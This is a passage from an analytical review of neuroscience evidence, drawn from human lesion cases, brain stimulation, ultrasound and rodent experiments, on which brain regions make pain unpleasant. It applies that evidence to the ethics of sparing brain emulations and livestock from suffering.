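Activity in a region during pain does not show that the region makes the pain unpleasant, because the region may be responding to something that usually accompanies pain. The same limit applies to Rainville's PET scans. *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals* (2016) shows how misleading such activity can be. Tim Salomons and colleagues gave pinpricks to two people with congenital insensitivity to pain and to four people who felt pain normally. The "pain matrix", a set of regions including the ACC and insula that usually respond when something hurts, responded in much the same way in both groups.

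The two people felt no pain, but they could still feel something sharp pressing on the skin. Their brains probably responded to a sudden, noticeable sensation. Much of the activity that earlier studies had attributed to pain may have had the same cause.

With only two people and a comparison of overall activity, the experiment might have missed a difference that pattern analysis would detect. Even so, it shows that this general response in the ACC and insula is not sufficient for pain. A scan of an intact brain cannot show whether pain can be unpleasant without these regions. The case of Greenspan's patient, who found heat more unpleasant after his cingulotomy, suggests that it can. A stricter test would involve someone who had also lost the insula and amygdala.

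### A patient without most of the pain matrix

Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2016) describe such a man in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage to the insula, anterior cingulate, and amygdala*. A herpes infection of the brain in 1980 had destroyed large parts of all three regions in both hemispheres and left him with severe amnesia.

Feinstein's team exposed him to painful stimuli and compared him with healthy people. They recorded his ratings, facial expressions, cries, attempts to withdraw and bodily reactions such as changes in heart rate. His responses were at least normal on every measure and excessive on some. He said the pain was unpleasant, and his behaviour was consistent with this. The team concluded that the three regions are not necessary for the suffering in pain, and may instead help to regulate it.

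This is the most serious evidence against a common affective hub in the cingulate. If the ACC made pain unpleasant, its loss should have made him more like the smiling woman with asymbolia. His case also complicates the usual explanation of asymbolia. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula and were indifferent to pain, but this man was not indifferent, even though he had lost most of the insula on both sides. Perhaps asymbolia depends on damage to neighbouring tissue or connections that he still had.

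A supporter of the hub hypothesis could point out that, although the damage was extensive, small parts of the damaged regions survived, and the infection largely spared the thalamus, the brainstem and the somatosensory cortex. The surviving parts might have been enough to make pain unpleasant. But if so, a cingulotomy, which destroys far less, should have little effect on unpleasantness, and the relief that pain patients report would need another explanation.

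His brain had also had decades to reorganise, so an intact adult might need the ACC even though he could manage without it. If operators weakened an emulation's cingulate and kept the emulation running, the rest of its brain might also adapt and gradually restore the unpleasantness. Something similar may happen in cingulotomy patients whose relief fades.

The experiment tested only brief pain. As with Greenspan's patient, it therefore leaves open whether the damage had reduced the man's dread about what a pain means. His amnesia would have made that hard to test.

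### Children born without most of their cortex

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that feeling may not require the cortex. His human evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, in which most of the cortex is lost before birth and fluid fills the space. Merker spent a week with several of these children and their families. The children were awake and responded to people around them. They smiled and laughed when they seemed pleased, and fussed, arched their backs and cried when they seemed upset.

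Merker proposed that structures in the upper brainstem combine information about the body's needs, the surroundings and the available actions, and that this is enough for a basic form of consciousness. He cited experiments in which rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth could still play, mate and defend themselves. If he is right, an emulation's brainstem could produce distress even if its entire cingulate were inactive.

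The main objection is that crying and smiling, like a withdrawal reflex, do not prove feeling, since the brainstem can organise a cry or a grimace. Merker replies that the children's behaviour is too varied and too closely related to events around them to consist of reflexes. This makes feeling more likely, but unlike Feinstein's patient, the children cannot confirm it in words.

Many of these children have some remaining cortex, often at the back of the brain, though it may not work properly. Because they lost the rest before birth, their brainstems may have developed abilities that an ordinary adult's brainstem lacks. So Merker's argument does not show that distress in ordinary adults arises in the brainstem, though it does make it unsafe to assume that an emulation without a working cortex would feel nothing.

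### What a lesion would do

The evidence leaves three possibilities, which make different predictions about weakening the dorsal ACC.

If the region is a common affective hub, weakening it should make pain, grief, panic and nausea less unpleasant, by similar amounts and at about the same time. Destroying it should end their unpleasantness entirely. Cingulotomy has not had such broad effects. The small size of the lesions could explain weak relief, but not why OCD improved much more than depression in Sheth's patients. Feinstein's patient is even harder to reconcile with a common hub, unless the hub lies in tissue he still had.

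If the region instead contains separate circuits that overlap, a lesion could relieve several kinds of distress by damaging several circuits. How much it relieved each kind would depend on the lesion's position and the patient's anatomy, so one person might get relief from pain and another from obsessions. Woo's and Kragel's results are consistent with this explanation. The overlap would also explain why the operation can reduce initiative, since circuits for choosing and starting actions lie in the same place. An emulation's operators would then need to find the right neurons for each kind of distress and intervene on each separately.

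Distress may also depend on a network spread across the brain, as Čeko's results suggest, or on structures below the cortex. In that case, weakening the dorsal ACC might change how people attend to their distress, regulate it or act on it, but leave much of the unpleasantness. It might even make pain worse, as it seems to have done for Greenspan's patient. To remove the unpleasantness, the operators would have to alter many regions at once, or interfere with parts of the brainstem that also keep a person awake.

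A single hub in the dorsal ACC is the least likely of the three possibilities. The other two are compatible, because the cingulate could contain separate circuits that each belong to a wider network. That combination fits the scans and the lesion cases best. If it is correct, one change to an emulation's cingulate would be much less likely to protect it from panic or grief than if a single hub served all distress.

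## Narrower interventions: electrodes, ultrasound and silenced cells

If the cingulate contains several circuits side by side, a surgeon who destroys a cubic centimetre of it will damage some that have nothing to do with pain. The loss of initiative after cingulotomy may come from that damage rather than the relief itself. More selective methods could show whether patients can have the relief without the loss. Doctors can switch off a stimulating electrode, and they can aim ultrasound at the cingulate without opening the skull. In rodents, researchers can silence chosen cells while neighbouring ones keep working.

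### Electrodes in the cingulum bundle

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants fine electrodes that carry pulses from a small generator elsewhere in the body. *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain* reports that surgeons tried stimulating the cingulate during operations in the 1960s, but the relief was brief. Permanent implants in the ACC came decades later. Spooner and colleagues treated the first patient, a man with pain from a spinal cord injury. They also implanted an electrode in his periventricular grey, an older target for pain. *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia* reports that stimulating the ACC relieved his pain better, and that he became less fearful, anxious and depressed. Such broad relief would be expected if the ACC were a common affective hub, but his mood might also have improved simply because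 he was in less pain.

Kollenburg and colleagues pooled this case with four other reports, three from Boccard's group and one from Levi and colleagues, who treated five people with pain after strokes in the thalamus. Kollenburg's team counted a 30% fall in pain or painkiller use as a response, as they did for cingulotomy. Ten of 17 patients had responded by six months, and eight of 14 at 12 months or more.

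| Report | By 6 months | At 12 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Spooner, one patient | 1 of 1 | not reported |
| Boccard, one patient | not reported | 1 of 1 |
| Boccard, series of 24 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 at 12 months, 0 of 4 at 24, 2 of 8 at 36 |
| Levi, five patients | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 at 18 months |

The later total uses Boccard's figure for 12 months, although Kollenburg and colleagues say they took the last follow-up within each period, which in this series was at 36 months. By that rule the total would be five of 14, or 36% instead of 57%. They also had to read Boccard's response rates off a plot, so the counts are approximate. Even so, relief clearly faded in this series, as it does for many cingulotomy patients. Kollenburg and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to long-term stimulation, which also happens in some people who have DBS for tremor.

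Being able to switch off the current did not make the treatment safer than a lesion. In Boccard's series of 24 patients, stimulation caused seizures in two and epilepsy in two more (17% in total), and the epilepsy continued after the stimulation stopped. Five patients had infections, and surgeons removed their implants. Kollenburg and colleagues put the seizure rate at 8.5%, or four of 47 patients, compared with 3.1% after cingulotomy. The true rate may be higher, because the 47 also include an earlier Boccard series of 16 people, some of whom were probably counted twice. Both series list one patient with a head injury and one with unexplained chest pain.

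The review's figure for reduced semantic fluency, measured by tasks such as naming animals, has a similar problem. Kollenburg and colleagues report that three of 47 patients (6.4%) declined slightly, but Boccard's team had tested only eight people. Two of the eight improved, so ordinary variation between test sessions could explain the declines. Boccard's group separately described a more worrying case. After two years of stimulation, one patient's pain had fallen by 55%, but the patient had become more apathetic and worse at planning and controlling behaviour. If the stimulation caused this, a person can lose drive without losing any cingulate tissue.

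It is also unclear what these electrodes do. Boccard's team placed most of the contacts in the cingulum bundle and the deepest one in the corpus callosum, so "ACC stimulation" in these patients was largely stimulation of white matter. Surgeons first hoped that rapid pulses would silence nearby cell bodies, much as a lesion does, but pulses can also drive passing fibres and so affect distant regions. In *Pain Inhibition by Optogenetic Activation of Specific Anterior Cingulate Cortical Neurons*, Gu, Uhelski and colleagues (2015) suggest that electrodes work poorly because they activate excitatory and inhibitory cells together. When they used light to activate only the inhibitory cells in the ACC of mice, pain behaviour fell sharply.

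None of these reports clearly separates the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness. At six months, average pain in Boccard's series had fallen by 45% on a single numerical scale and by 36% on the McGill Pain Questionnaire. The McGill includes words for how pain feels, such as "throbbing", and words for its emotional effect, such as "fearful", so a total score mixes the two. *Single Electrode Deep Brain Stimulation with Dual Targeting at Dual Frequency* criticises the measures in Boccard's earlier series for giving too little weight to pain's affective side.

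Patients' comments and requests hint at a separate effect. They called their pain "less bothersome", much as Foltz and White's patients had. Some with only modest relief asked for the stimulator to be turned on, or for a new generator when the old one ran down. They may have valued a change that a pain score does not capture, or they may have expected the device to help. Comparing real stimulation with sham, without telling patients which they were receiving, would help distinguish these explanations.

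### A blinded trial in the ventral striatum

Scott Lempka and colleagues made such a comparison at a different site. Their *Randomized clinical trial of deep brain stimulation for poststroke pain* (2017) tested electrodes in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, and in the neighbouring white matter that capsulotomy cuts. Ten people with pain after a stroke entered the trial, and nine completed the randomised phase, which consisted of three months of real stimulation and three months of sham, in random order.

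The trial's main goal was to cut pain-related disability by at least half in half of the patients. It missed this goal and its secondary ones, but during real stimulation the patients scored significantly better on depression and on the affective words of the McGill questionnaire. This is closer to a separation of unpleasantness from intensity than anything in the ACC reports. It is still weak evidence, because when many measures are compared in nine people, some can be expected to differ by chance. The affective words also include "fearful", so a patient could have scored better because her pain worried her less, even if it felt just as bad.

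The result suggests that the cingulate is not the only place to reduce the affective side of pain. Another possibility is to combine targets. *Treatment of Chronic Refractory Pain by Combined Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a feasibility study in which patients receive electrodes in both the anterior cingulum and the sensory thalamus, so that doctors can act on both the affective and sensory components of pain.

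### Focused ultrasound

Low-intensity focused ultrasound sends sound waves through the skull so that they converge on a small target. It changes the activity of neurons there without the heat that surgeons use to make lesions. Researchers can also give convincing sham sessions, which is much harder with brain surgery.

*Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*, a review from April 2026, describes a trial in people with chronic pain that compared 40 minutes of ultrasound to the ACC with 40 minutes of sham. Pain fell by up to about 60% right after the ultrasound and was still about 33% lower a week later. Both reductions were much larger than those after sham, and no patient had an adverse event. The trial is better evidence than any series of cingulotomies that changing activity in the ACC reduces pain, because none of those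 series had a sham group. But a week is a short follow-up, and a record of adverse events would not show the loss of initiative that Cohen's team found only by counting remarks, drawings and toys.

Other evidence in patients is weaker. In *Low-Energy Transcranial Navigation-Guided Focused Ultrasound for Neuropathic Pain* (Shin, Son and Kim, 2023), median pain fell from 10 to 7 in the 11 people treated, but there was no comparison group. *Effect of Low-Intensity Transcranial Focused Ultrasound Stimulation on Neuropathic Pain* (Mori, Hoshikuma and colleagues, August 2026) is a published plan for a placebo-controlled trial with three groups.

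The published accounts of these trials give overall pain scores and ratings of how much pain interferes with life. Neither shows whether the ultrasound made the pain weaker or only less unpleasant. An experiment with mice suggests that it may weaken pain. In *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation of the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Reduces Neuropathic Pain*, mice with nerve injuries tolerated more pressure on the paw after ultrasound to the ACC, which researchers usually take as a sign of reduced sensitivity.

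The target probably matters as well. *The efficacy and mechanisms of low-intensity transcranial ultrasound stimulation on pain*, a systematic review, describes a sham-controlled experiment in which 23 healthy adults received ultrasound to the front or back of the left insula during brief, painful bursts of heat. Ultrasound to either part weakened the brain's electrical response to the heat, but only ultrasound to the back lowered pain ratings. Gerrans and other writers on pain place distress nearer the front of the insula, so they would probably have expected the front to matter more for how bad the pain felt. The experiment could not test that prediction because it used a single pain rating, which does not separate how bad the pain felt from how intense it was.

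### How conditioned place avoidance works

Rodents cannot rate the sensation and unpleasantness of pain separately, so researchers compare two kinds of behaviour. They treat quick responses to injury, such as pulling a paw away, as signs of sensory detection. To measure unpleasantness, they observe whether an animal later avoids the place where it was hurt. *Acupuncture alleviates affective dimension of pain in a rat model* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical version of this test, called conditioned place avoidance.

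1. On the first day, a rat moves freely between two distinct compartments for 10 minutes, and the experimenters record how long it spends in each.
2. On the second day, the rat spends 30 minutes in one compartment without pain. The experimenters then inject an irritant into its hind paw, wait two hours for the paw to become inflamed, and put the rat in the other compartment for 30 minutes.
3. On the third day, the rat chooses freely again. If it spends less time in the compartment where its paw hurt than it did on the first day, the difference is its avoidance score.

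A rat whose spinal cord had been cut off from its brain could still pull its paw away, but it could not pass this test, which requires connecting the pain with the compartment, remembering the connection overnight and acting on it.

### The lesion experiment of 2001

Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001), in *The affective component of pain in rodents*, combined this test with an injection of formalin, which causes pain within minutes. During the painful session they recorded how much each rat lifted, licked and flinched its paw. Some rats had lesions in the rostral (front) part of the ACC, and others in the caudal (rear) part.

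Rats with rostral lesions lifted, licked and flinched as much as other rats, but they later avoided the compartment less. Caudal lesions did not reduce avoidance. Johansen and colleagues concluded that neurons in the ACC are necessary for the "aversiveness" of nociceptive stimulation. They presented their results as the first direct evidence that the region makes pain unpleasant and does not just respond to it.

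A later paper, *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, shows roughly how large the effect is. Rats with sham lesions cut their average time in the painful compartment from 305 seconds to 184. Rats with ACC lesions went from 316 seconds to 365, a change that could easily have been due to chance. Other laboratories have found the same pattern in mice. In *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, destroying ACC neurons abolished avoidance of a place paired with inflammatory pain but left the inflamed paw just as sensitive to pressure.

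Cingulotomy damages fibres as well as cortex, so its effects could come from either, and some of these experiments help to separate the two. *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* describes lesions made in mice with ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells but mostly spares the fibres passing between them. The lesions showed that the rostral ACC contributed to the affective component of pain but not to the sensory one. The researchers then transplanted inhibitory cells into the region, which also made the pain of a nerve injury less aversive. In mice, at least, inhibiting the cortex is therefore enough to make pain less aversive, without destroying it or cutting the cingulum bundle.

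The position of the lesions makes the rats harder to compare with patients. Surgeons operate on the midcingulate, which probably corresponds better to the caudal part of a rat's ACC, where lesions had no effect on avoidance. If so, a surgeon would have to aim further forward to reproduce the 2001 result. This might also help explain why Greenspan's patient still found heat unpleasant after his cingulotomy, since the lesion had spared the front of the ACC.

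### Less unpleasant pain or poorer learning

A rat that returns to the painful compartment may have found the pain less unpleasant. Or it may have suffered as much as any other rat but not remembered where, or not acted on the memory the next day. This objection is more serious if licking shows that the pain bothers the animal. Johansen's team treated licking as a sign of the pain's intensity and location. Other researchers treat an animal's attention to its wound as a sign that the wound bothers it, because the brain has to organise that behaviour. On that view, the rats with lesions were still bothered at the time and had lost only the ability to learn from the experience.

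One way to check is to test whether the same animals can learn to avoid something else. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites an experiment in which ACC lesions blocked avoidance of a place paired with formalin but not of a place paired with electric shocks. Injections into the rostral ACC that blocked ERK, an enzyme that helps neurons store changes, had a similar effect in rats. The rats no longer learned to avoid the place where formalin had hurt them, but they could still connect a place with a bad experience, since they avoided places paired with shocks or with a drug that rats dislike although it causes no injury.

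This is good evidence against a general learning deficit, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Blocking an enzyme involved in memory might stop the ACC from storing a particular kind of pain memory and leave the pain itself as bad as ever. And if ACC lesions took the unpleasantness out of all pain, rats with lesions should not have minded the shocks either. A likely explanation is that the ACC matters more for lasting pain than for brief pain. Similarly, when Vaccarino and Melzack injected a local anaesthetic into rats' cingulum bundles, it reduced the pain of formalin but not of shocks. The human cases also fit this explanation. Cingulotomy often helps people who have been in pain for months, but the two patients tested with brief painful heat found it more unpleasant after the operation.

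Blocking ERK in the rostral ACC did not prevent avoidance of the disliked drug. This is evidence against a common affective hub, because the drug was unpleasant without causing injury. But aversion to one drug is a poor proxy for grief or panic, and the block left most other activity in the region intact.

Other experiments did find learning problems. In *Pavlovian fear memory induced by activation in the anterior cingulate cortex*, researchers silenced the ACC of six mice 15 minutes before foot shocks. These mice later showed less fear of the sound and surroundings that had accompanied the shocks than six mice injected with saline did. In *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus*, rats with ACC lesions behaved differently from other rats when tested 30 seconds after a shock, though the lesions did not impair their longer-term avoidance. These results could mean that the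 shocks felt less bad, that the animals learned less from them, or both, so it is unsafe to treat shock learning as proof that memory is intact.

Silencing cells temporarily can help separate their role when an animal is hurt from their role when it later makes its choice, which a permanent lesion cannot do because the tissue is missing both times. *Differential Role of Anterior Cingulate Cortical Glutamatergic Neurons in Pain-Related Aversion Learning* reports that inhibiting excitatory ACC cells with light stopped rats from avoiding the place paired with formalin, but did not change how they reacted to the pain in their paws. Activating the same cells reduced those reactions in males and increased them in females. The ACC can therefore affect an animal's immediate responses to pain as well as what it learns, perhaps differently in the two sexes.

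Chronic pain makes the division even less clear. In *Electroacupuncture Relieves Neuropathic Pain by Suppressing ACC Pyramidal Activity via mGluR5 Inhibition*, silencing excitatory ACC cells made mice with injured nerves less sensitive to pressure and heat, but did not change the sensitivity of healthy mice. So quietening the ACC in a person with chronic pain might weaken the pain itself.

Researchers can also test what an animal will do to get relief. A rat in continuous pain comes to prefer a compartment where it received a painkiller, but a rat whose pain is not unpleasant has little relief to gain. Qu, King and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Lesion of the Rostral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Eliminates the Aversiveness* that rostral lesions removed the unpleasantness of continuing pain from cut nerves. The animal still has to learn this preference, so the test needs its own check that the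 animal can learn to prefer a place for other reasons.

Genetic differences raise the same question. *Involvement of P311 in the affective, but not in the sensory component* reports that mice without P311, a small protein abundant in the ACC, amygdala and insula, reacted normally to heat, pressure and formalin but were less likely to avoid the compartment paired with formalin. Anyone who proposes to breed livestock with less pain affect would need to know whether such animals suffer less or only remember their pain less well.

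The best answer to the learning objection is a test that requires no memory. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng and colleagues, 2014) reviews methods that measure whether a rodent escapes a painful stimulus as well as whether it avoids one later. An animal doesn't need to remember anything from the day before to escape a needle or a hot surface that is hurting it.

### Silencing pain cells in the amygdala

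Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) used tests of this kind in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*. They silenced far fewer cells than a lesion destroys, in the basolateral amygdala, which helps register whether an event is good or bad.

Miniature microscopes attached to the heads of mice showed individual neurons lighting up as the animals moved about. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. Many of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face. About 6% of the active neurons responded only to the painful stimuli. Cells that responded to sugar water were mixed in with the pain cells, and only some cells responded to both, so an electrode or a surgeon's lesion could not have separated the two groups.

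To silence the pain cells, Corder's team used mice engineered so that neurons active at a chosen time would switch on an added gene for an artificial receptor. They pricked the animals' paws, and the neurons that responded began to make the receptor. When the team later gave the mice clozapine-N-oxide, a drug that acts on this receptor, those cells became less active, while the activity of neighbouring cells did not change. The drug had no effect on pain behaviour in mice without the receptor.

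With the cells silenced, the mice still noticed touch at the usual threshold and pulled their paws away from needles, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. The team had labelled cells that responded to pinpricks, yet silencing them also reduced these reactions to painful heat and cold. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, mice with active pain cells soon learned to avoid the ends, while mice with silenced cells went there more often and stayed longer.

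The track involves learning, but the attempts to escape do not, so poor memory cannot explain all of the change. Corder and colleagues also tested for several other possible losses.

| Possible loss | Test | Result with the pain cells silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation and reflexes | Touch threshold and paw withdrawal | No change |
| Interest in rewards | Preference for sugar water | No loss, and some increase in mice new to sugar |
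| Ability to learn | Developing the preference for sugar water | No slower than usual |
| Normal level of anxiety | Time in the exposed arms of a raised maze | No change |

The team did not find that the pain cells controlled movement either. Amygdala activity did not rise and fall with how much the mice explored, and the mice with silenced cells moved readily into the hot and cold zones, which they would not have done if they were generally sluggish.

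The benefit extended to chronic pain. After the team injured a nerve, a light touch began to activate many more of the pain cells, and the mice tried to escape from it. When the team silenced the cells that now responded to touch, the mice were still abnormally quick to withdraw their paws, but they tried much less to escape. They also showed almost no preference for a comfortable floor over a cold one.

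Of the experiments described here, this one provides the best evidence that unpleasantness can be reduced with little other loss. It is also evidence against a common hub, at least in these cells, because pain behaviour fell and anxiety did not. An emulation treated in the same way might find pain less unpleasant but remain just as prone to panic. However, the team tested anxiety in only one way, and did not test whether silencing the cells made the mice less upset by bitter tastes or loud noises, to which some of the same cells respond.

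The mice did lose some protection. An animal that lingers on a dangerously hot surface resembles the asymbolia patients who did not pull away from flames. Its intact reflexes would help only a little, because withdrawing a paw does not take the animal somewhere cooler. This loss may be hard to avoid, since a treatment that removed the unpleasantness would also remove the motive to escape.

Silencing the cells may also have broken the link between pain and action while leaving the pain as bad as ever. The tests with sugar water rule out a general loss of drive, but not one specific to pain. A mouse cannot report that it wants to leave but is not acting on that desire. The operators of an emulation could check this more directly than Corder's team could, by silencing cells just as selectively and then asking the emulation to rate the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately.

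The evidence from people with amygdala damage is mixed. Corder and colleagues cite rare cases in which patients could detect and distinguish painful stimuli but did not find them unpleasant. But Feinstein's patient had lost much of the amygdala on both sides and still found pain unpleasant. His brain had had decades to adapt, whereas Corder's team tested mice about an hour after giving the drug. If adaptation explains the difference, the effect of silencing these cells might also fade with long use.

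### Opioid-sensitive cells in the cingulate

Corder's laboratory later applied the same approach to the ACC, targeting cells that respond to opioids. Morphine acts on mu-opioid receptors throughout the nervous system, so it can cause addiction and other harms as well as relieve pain. Some evidence suggests that the receptors in the ACC affect how bad pain feels. When researchers blocked opioid signals in the rostral ACC of rats with nerve injuries or surgical wounds, the rats no longer came to prefer a place where they had received a painkiller, even one that was not an opioid.

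*Human OPRM1 and murine Oprm1 promoter driven viral constructs for genetic access* describes a way to reach only these cells. A virus carries a gene with a switch copied from the mu-opioid receptor gene, so only cells that normally make that receptor turn it on. The gene produces an artificial receptor, the kind Corder's team used in the amygdala. When a drug activates it, the cell quietens through much the same chemical steps that morphine sets off. The researchers tested the method in the spinal cords of mice, where it strongly reduced responses to painful stimuli. Quietening cells there works like a temporary sensory cut, while using the same tool in the ACC is a hub intervention.

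When the laboratory's ACC results appeared in *Nature*, Penn Medicine compared the potential gene therapy to a volume knob that turns down pain and leaves everything else untouched. The goal was to relieve pain with little or no risk of addiction. Leaving everything else untouched would be remarkable in this region, where neurons also respond to rewards, effort and conflict. Rodent studies give reason for caution. According to *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia*, activating one group of ACC cells in rodents produced behaviour resembling anxiety and depression without making their paws less sensitive, and electrical pulses to the region made the animals freeze as if afraid.

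So the checks on reward, anxiety and movement matter even more in the ACC than in the amygdala, and some would have to go beyond mazes and sugar water. Cohen's patients could still do what an examiner asked and fell behind only when they had to start something themselves. A mouse that drinks sugar water placed in front of it and runs normally along a track might have the same problem. A better test would let the mouse explore a varied space with no cue or reward and count how often it started something new. If opioid-sensitive cells in the ACC can be silenced without reducing that count, the relief of pain and the loss of initiative depend on different cells.

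## Choosing between the two strategies in an emulated brain

Corder's laboratory needed an added gene and a drug to quieten chosen cells in a mouse, whereas the operators of an emulation could quieten simulated cells by changing some numbers. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every claim about the results of editing one is an inference from patients, animals and ordinary software. Philosophers have still proposed several ways to protect emulations from pain, which differ in where they would act.

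### Virtual painkillers and omitted pain systems

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, credits the philosopher Anders Sandberg with pioneering the ethics of emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. As BioEdge reports it, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as objectionable as pinching a real mouse's.

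In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that treating emulated animals well may mean giving them virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he says that virtual painkillers might be much better than real ones, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain".

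If the pain signals are those that come up the spinal cord, leaving them out cuts off sensory input. The phrase "pain systems" is vaguer. One engineer might leave out only the nociceptors, while another might also leave out the insula and the ACC, which would remove far more than pain. A virtual painkiller could act on either the signals or the brain's response to them, and a faithful copy of morphine's effects would weaken both.

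Ars Technica points out that leaving out pain signals solves the problem only if pain is the animals' sole source of suffering. Sandberg lists many other ethical problems. They include a monotonous environment, damaged emulations and endless hibernation, and leaving out pain signals would solve none of these.

IEET's *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible* suggests a different target. Drawing on pain asymbolia, the article suggests that pain hurts because of how the brain represents danger to the body, and that this representation depends on several regions, such as part of the insula and the neighbouring parietal operculum. It concludes that pain could play a much smaller part in the lives of humans and other intelligent systems. Altering this mechanism would leave the sensory pathways alone, as a hub intervention does. But because the mechanism is specific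 to bodily danger, an emulation altered in this way might still feel grief as strongly as before.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022 Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a more detailed strategy, which they call Access, Monitor, Prevent (AMP). It has three steps.

1. **Access.** Developers create an advanced digital system only if it is "functionally connected" to a normally functioning human. Two systems are functionally connected if a series of small replacements could turn one into the other without changing how the whole works, at the level of detail that determines behaviour. No single replacement may exceed 10% of the system. Nobody has to carry out the series, as long as the laws of nature allow it.
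2. **Monitor.** Developers track the system's functional states, including what it reports and any neural signs of suffering that science has identified in humans.
3. **Prevent.** Developers keep the system out of every state that would be a sign of suffering in a human.

The first step relies on the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Suppose engineers replace a man's neurons a few at a time with chips that do exactly what the neurons did, while he looks at a red apple, and suppose the finished digital brain would see the apple as green. At some point, one small replacement must then cause a large change in his experience. If the engineers switched back and forth across that point, his experience of the apple would alternate between red and green. But because his brain's functioning never changes, he would keep saying that he noticed nothing odd. Saad and Bradley find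 it implausible that a rational person could miss so large a change, so they conclude that the digital brain's experiences are similar to the man's.

The same reasoning would apply to a digital brain that was in agony while the matching human was comfortable, but it rules out only large differences. A slight ache could come and go unnoticed, so AMP cannot guarantee that a digital copy of a comfortable person feels exactly as comfortable.

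The guarantee also covers a narrow group. Saad and Bradley define normally functioning humans as conscious, rational adults whose minds are unaffected by cognitive impairment, psychiatric disorder, drugs or technological changes. Developers may prevent suffering by shielding the system from whatever would cause it, or by changing how the system processes such stimuli. They may not simply remove a "pain center", because the result would no longer work like a normal human mind. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that AMP therefore forbids some changes that would make digital minds less prone to suffering.

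### Whether an altered emulation would pass

Some ways of cutting sensory input should pass the test. If the simulated body never sends a nociceptive signal, the emulated brain keeps its normal organisation and is like that of a person who happens never to get hurt. Deleting the spinothalamic tract would probably fail, because a normal human has one. Saad and Bradley do not apply the test to either case, so both conclusions are inferences from its wording.

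A cingulotomised emulation would match the brain of a person who has had a cingulotomy, which is a technological change to the brain and has probably reduced that person's initiative. No series of replacements that preserves function could connect the emulation to someone without the lesion, because the two would behave differently.

Saad and Bradley also consider relaxing the test, for example by accepting people who do not function normally, or whose minds have been altered by drugs or technology, as long as others can find out what they experience. Cingulotomy patients might qualify, since they can answer direct questions about their pain. A copy of such a patient's brain would then have a human counterpart whom researchers had interviewed.

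Operators would probably prefer a more selective edit than the surgeon's lesion, though. No patient has had one, so nobody can report what it feels like. The relaxed test would therefore give more assurance about the lesion than about the selective edit. Doctors could get the missing reports by first trying an equivalent treatment in people, such as the gene therapy that Corder's laboratory hopes to develop for opioid-sensitive cells in the ACC.

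### The disabled pain centre

Saad and Bradley suggested a more ambitious change in 2022, that engineers might one day give digital minds an artificial form of pain asymbolia without the odd side effects of the natural condition. They expected such changes to reduce suffering without harming other abilities.

Their later paper is more pessimistic. Bradley and Saad imagine a company, OpenMind, that trains an emulation called Emma, whose starting state is an average of thousands of scanned brains. They consider disabling Emma's pain centre from the outset, but judge that this would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function. For comparison, they mention how hard it is to keep people out of one psychological state without changing the rest of their psychology. It is also hard to change a language model's behaviour in only one narrow domain.

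These comparisons show that a clean edit would be difficult, but not that it would do harm. Human cases provide some evidence of harm, since children born without pain injure themselves and Cohen's cingulotomy patients lost some initiative. But Emma is an unusual case because she has to develop a working mind over millions of years of simulated processing, and pain might help to shape it. An emulation copied from one ordinary adult would already have a working mind when its operators made the change. Bradley and Saad's objection is therefore stronger against leaving out a pain system at the start than against weakening one later.

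There may also be no single "pain center." If unpleasantness depends on a network spread across the brain, disabling one region might impair the emulation and still leave it in pain.

### Livestock that suffer less

The closest precedent is Adam Shriver's 2009 argument for replacing factory-farmed animals with ones engineered to suffer less. Decades of campaigning had not stopped the growth of factory farming, and Shriver, a philosopher whom the IASP task force later consulted, thought that anyone who cared about animal welfare should accept the replacement if it became possible. He drew on the experiments with ACC lesions in rodents, and on others in which the animals lacked certain genes active in the ACC. Livestock altered in this way would still detect an injury.

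Shriver's argument assumes that the farms will not change. Critics reply that making the animals easier to mistreat would remove a reason to change the farms. The philosopher Paul Thompson had already raised a related problem with the example of blind hens, which seem to cope better with crowding than sighted ones. Breeding hens to be blind might reduce their distress, but many people find the idea repugnant. If they are right, there is something wrong with fitting an animal to bad conditions, even if it suffers less.

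Pain is also only part of what is bad about a factory farm. A cow that minded pain less might still be frightened in a lorry or distressed when workers took her calf away.

Shriver wrote about the subject again in 2018, with Emilie McConnachie, and in 2019 Katrien Devolder and Matthias Eggel defended a similar change for most research animals.

The assumption that conditions cannot improve is harder to defend for emulations. Enlarging a simulated room costs almost nothing, unlike enlarging a barn, and operators who could edit the cingulate could also stop hurting the emulation. A hub intervention would make most sense for distress that a better environment could not prevent, such as grief for a husband who has died, rather than for loneliness, which company could relieve.

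Commercial pressure could still lead operators to alter the emulation instead. Bradley and Saad observe that many people prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that had good lives, and they expect the market for digital workers to work the same way. For a company, making an emulation mind its work less might be more profitable than giving it time off.

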